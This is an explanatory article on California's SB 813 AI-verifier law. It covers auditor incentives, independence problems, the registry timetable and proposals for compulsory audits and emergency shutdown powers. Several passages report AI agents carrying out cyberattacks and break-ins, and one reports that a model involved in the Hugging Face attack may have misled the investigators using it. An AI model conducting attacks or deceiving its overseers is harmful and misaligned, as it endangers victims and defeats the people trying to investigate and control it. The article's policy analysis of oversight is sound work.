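SB 813 has a modest effect on liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a hospital's AI system injures a patient. The developer can show the court a favourable audit, and the patient's lawyer can reply that the auditor missed the fault or that the developer ignored the auditor's advice. An audit report that lists uncorrected deficiencies could help the patient more than the developer. Failing to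 meet a standard under SB 813 does not by itself make a developer liable.

This evidence could soon matter. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Whether paid verifiers will be lenient

SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier a reasonable market rate but forbids any fee that depends on the result. This rules out the most direct way of buying approval, but the verifier still has a financial reason to want repeat business. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from one developer, regardless of its findings. If a harsh assessment lowers the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, the verifier's expected revenue for the following year falls by $800,000.

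Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories they want to work with again. This pressure does not come only from a desire for profit, because even a non-profit evaluator such as METR needs access to a laboratory's next model.

The agency can act against verifiers for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or incompetence, but only if it learns about the misconduct. Members of the public can report an auditor, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. But verifiers' annual reports to the state cover methods, funding and changes in governance, and don't have to include their findings about any company. SB 813 also doesn't require the agency to retest a sample of models to check for anything the verifiers missed.

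The legislature also weakened one safeguard. As CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows, the earlier bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed act bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer later therefore still has a reason to please it during the audit.

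Developers can also look for a more lenient verifier. Verifiers propose their own tests and methods when they apply for recognition, so some may be stricter than others, and SB 813 does not stop a developer from hiring a second verifier after a bad result from the first.

The loss of the legal shield probably does more to discourage lenient audits than the rules on fees do. Developers gain much less from a weak audit if it can't defeat a lawsuit and the other side can attack it in court. But they also have less reason to seek any audit, including a good one.

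A verifier also has difficulty staying independent when it needs the developer's technology. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators needed an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. A fee rule cannot fix this dependence, because the investigators had no other affordable way to read so much material.

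The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with checks on a sample of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI audits are harder to check than chimney readings, but the experiment addressed the problem of clients choosing their own auditors, which SB 813 does not address.

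The European Union already has a body that developers do not choose, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts set up in June 2026. The panel can warn the European Commission about a dangerous general-purpose model and so trigger the Commission's powers to investigate. But TNW points out that this arrangement does not settle who pays for the computing a large investigation needs.

### Building auditors before requiring audits

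California's SB 53 would originally have required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters removed that requirement in 2025 to reduce opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The 2026 acts set rules for auditors but place no obligation on the companies they would audit.

Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing the acts. His order of 18 September followed the break-ins by AI agents that summer. The order required the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Mondaq gives both dates for the registry in different places, and the later one matches Asianet Newsable's.

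| Step | Deadline or start date in the acts | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verifiers | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Bar unregistered people from covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |
| Require developers to have an audit | None | None |

Approving auditors before requiring audits avoids the problem the EU faced, where duties for high-risk AI were almost due before companies had standards to follow. If California later requires audits, it should already have a list of approved auditors and some experience supervising them. Working groups can also find out which tests are reliable before a failed test blocks a product.

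The law's weakness is that auditing firms may not invest in expensive expertise when developers do not have to hire them. There will be some demand, because the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, and investors may ask about audits. But if mainly careful developers volunteer, the company that most needs an audit may not get one.

Illinois took the opposite approach with a 2026 law that requires annual audits from 2028. The requirement guarantees customers for auditors, but the state may not have enough qualified auditors when it takes effect.

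### The proposal for compulsory oversight

Newsom's order also asked officials and outside experts to advise by 16 November on whether frontier developers should have verifiers working inside their laboratories and whether outsiders should check their safety filings. They also studied wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model, and a "kill switch", which is a tested way to shut down a dangerous model. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a shutdown capability.

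Hadfield was one of the four experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The resulting report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, have enough access to the models to run those tests, and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes.

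Making developers buy verification would bring California closer to Hadfield and Clark's theory than the signed acts do. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies hire them, which would move it away from the theory. Assigning them would remove much of the pressure on verifiers to be lenient, as it did in Gujarat, but also some of the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. The state could compromise by letting verifiers compete for its approval while officials decide which company each one assesses.

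The law would also give the state more power. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), officials could cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input and order an emergency shutdown when a developer could not or would not contain an imminent danger. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days.

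Another proposal is to put a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to verifiers and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service for AI research and safety testing. If verifiers could use CalCompute, they would depend less on free credits from the companies they assess, though they would still need access to the models.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, so they would do little at first for someone rejected by a biased hiring tool. The experts argue that auditors trained to test for catastrophic risks will make other harms easier to evaluate later. Some skills, such as designing a fair test, may carry over, but knowing how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons is not much preparation for auditing an employer.

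None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted a bill by late November and wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators were due back on 7 December, which left them a few weeks to settle questions that SB 813 had left open for more than a year. The proposal does not depend entirely on that deadline, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, though he did not mention compulsory audits. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the debate on independent evaluation but did not endorse every recommendation.
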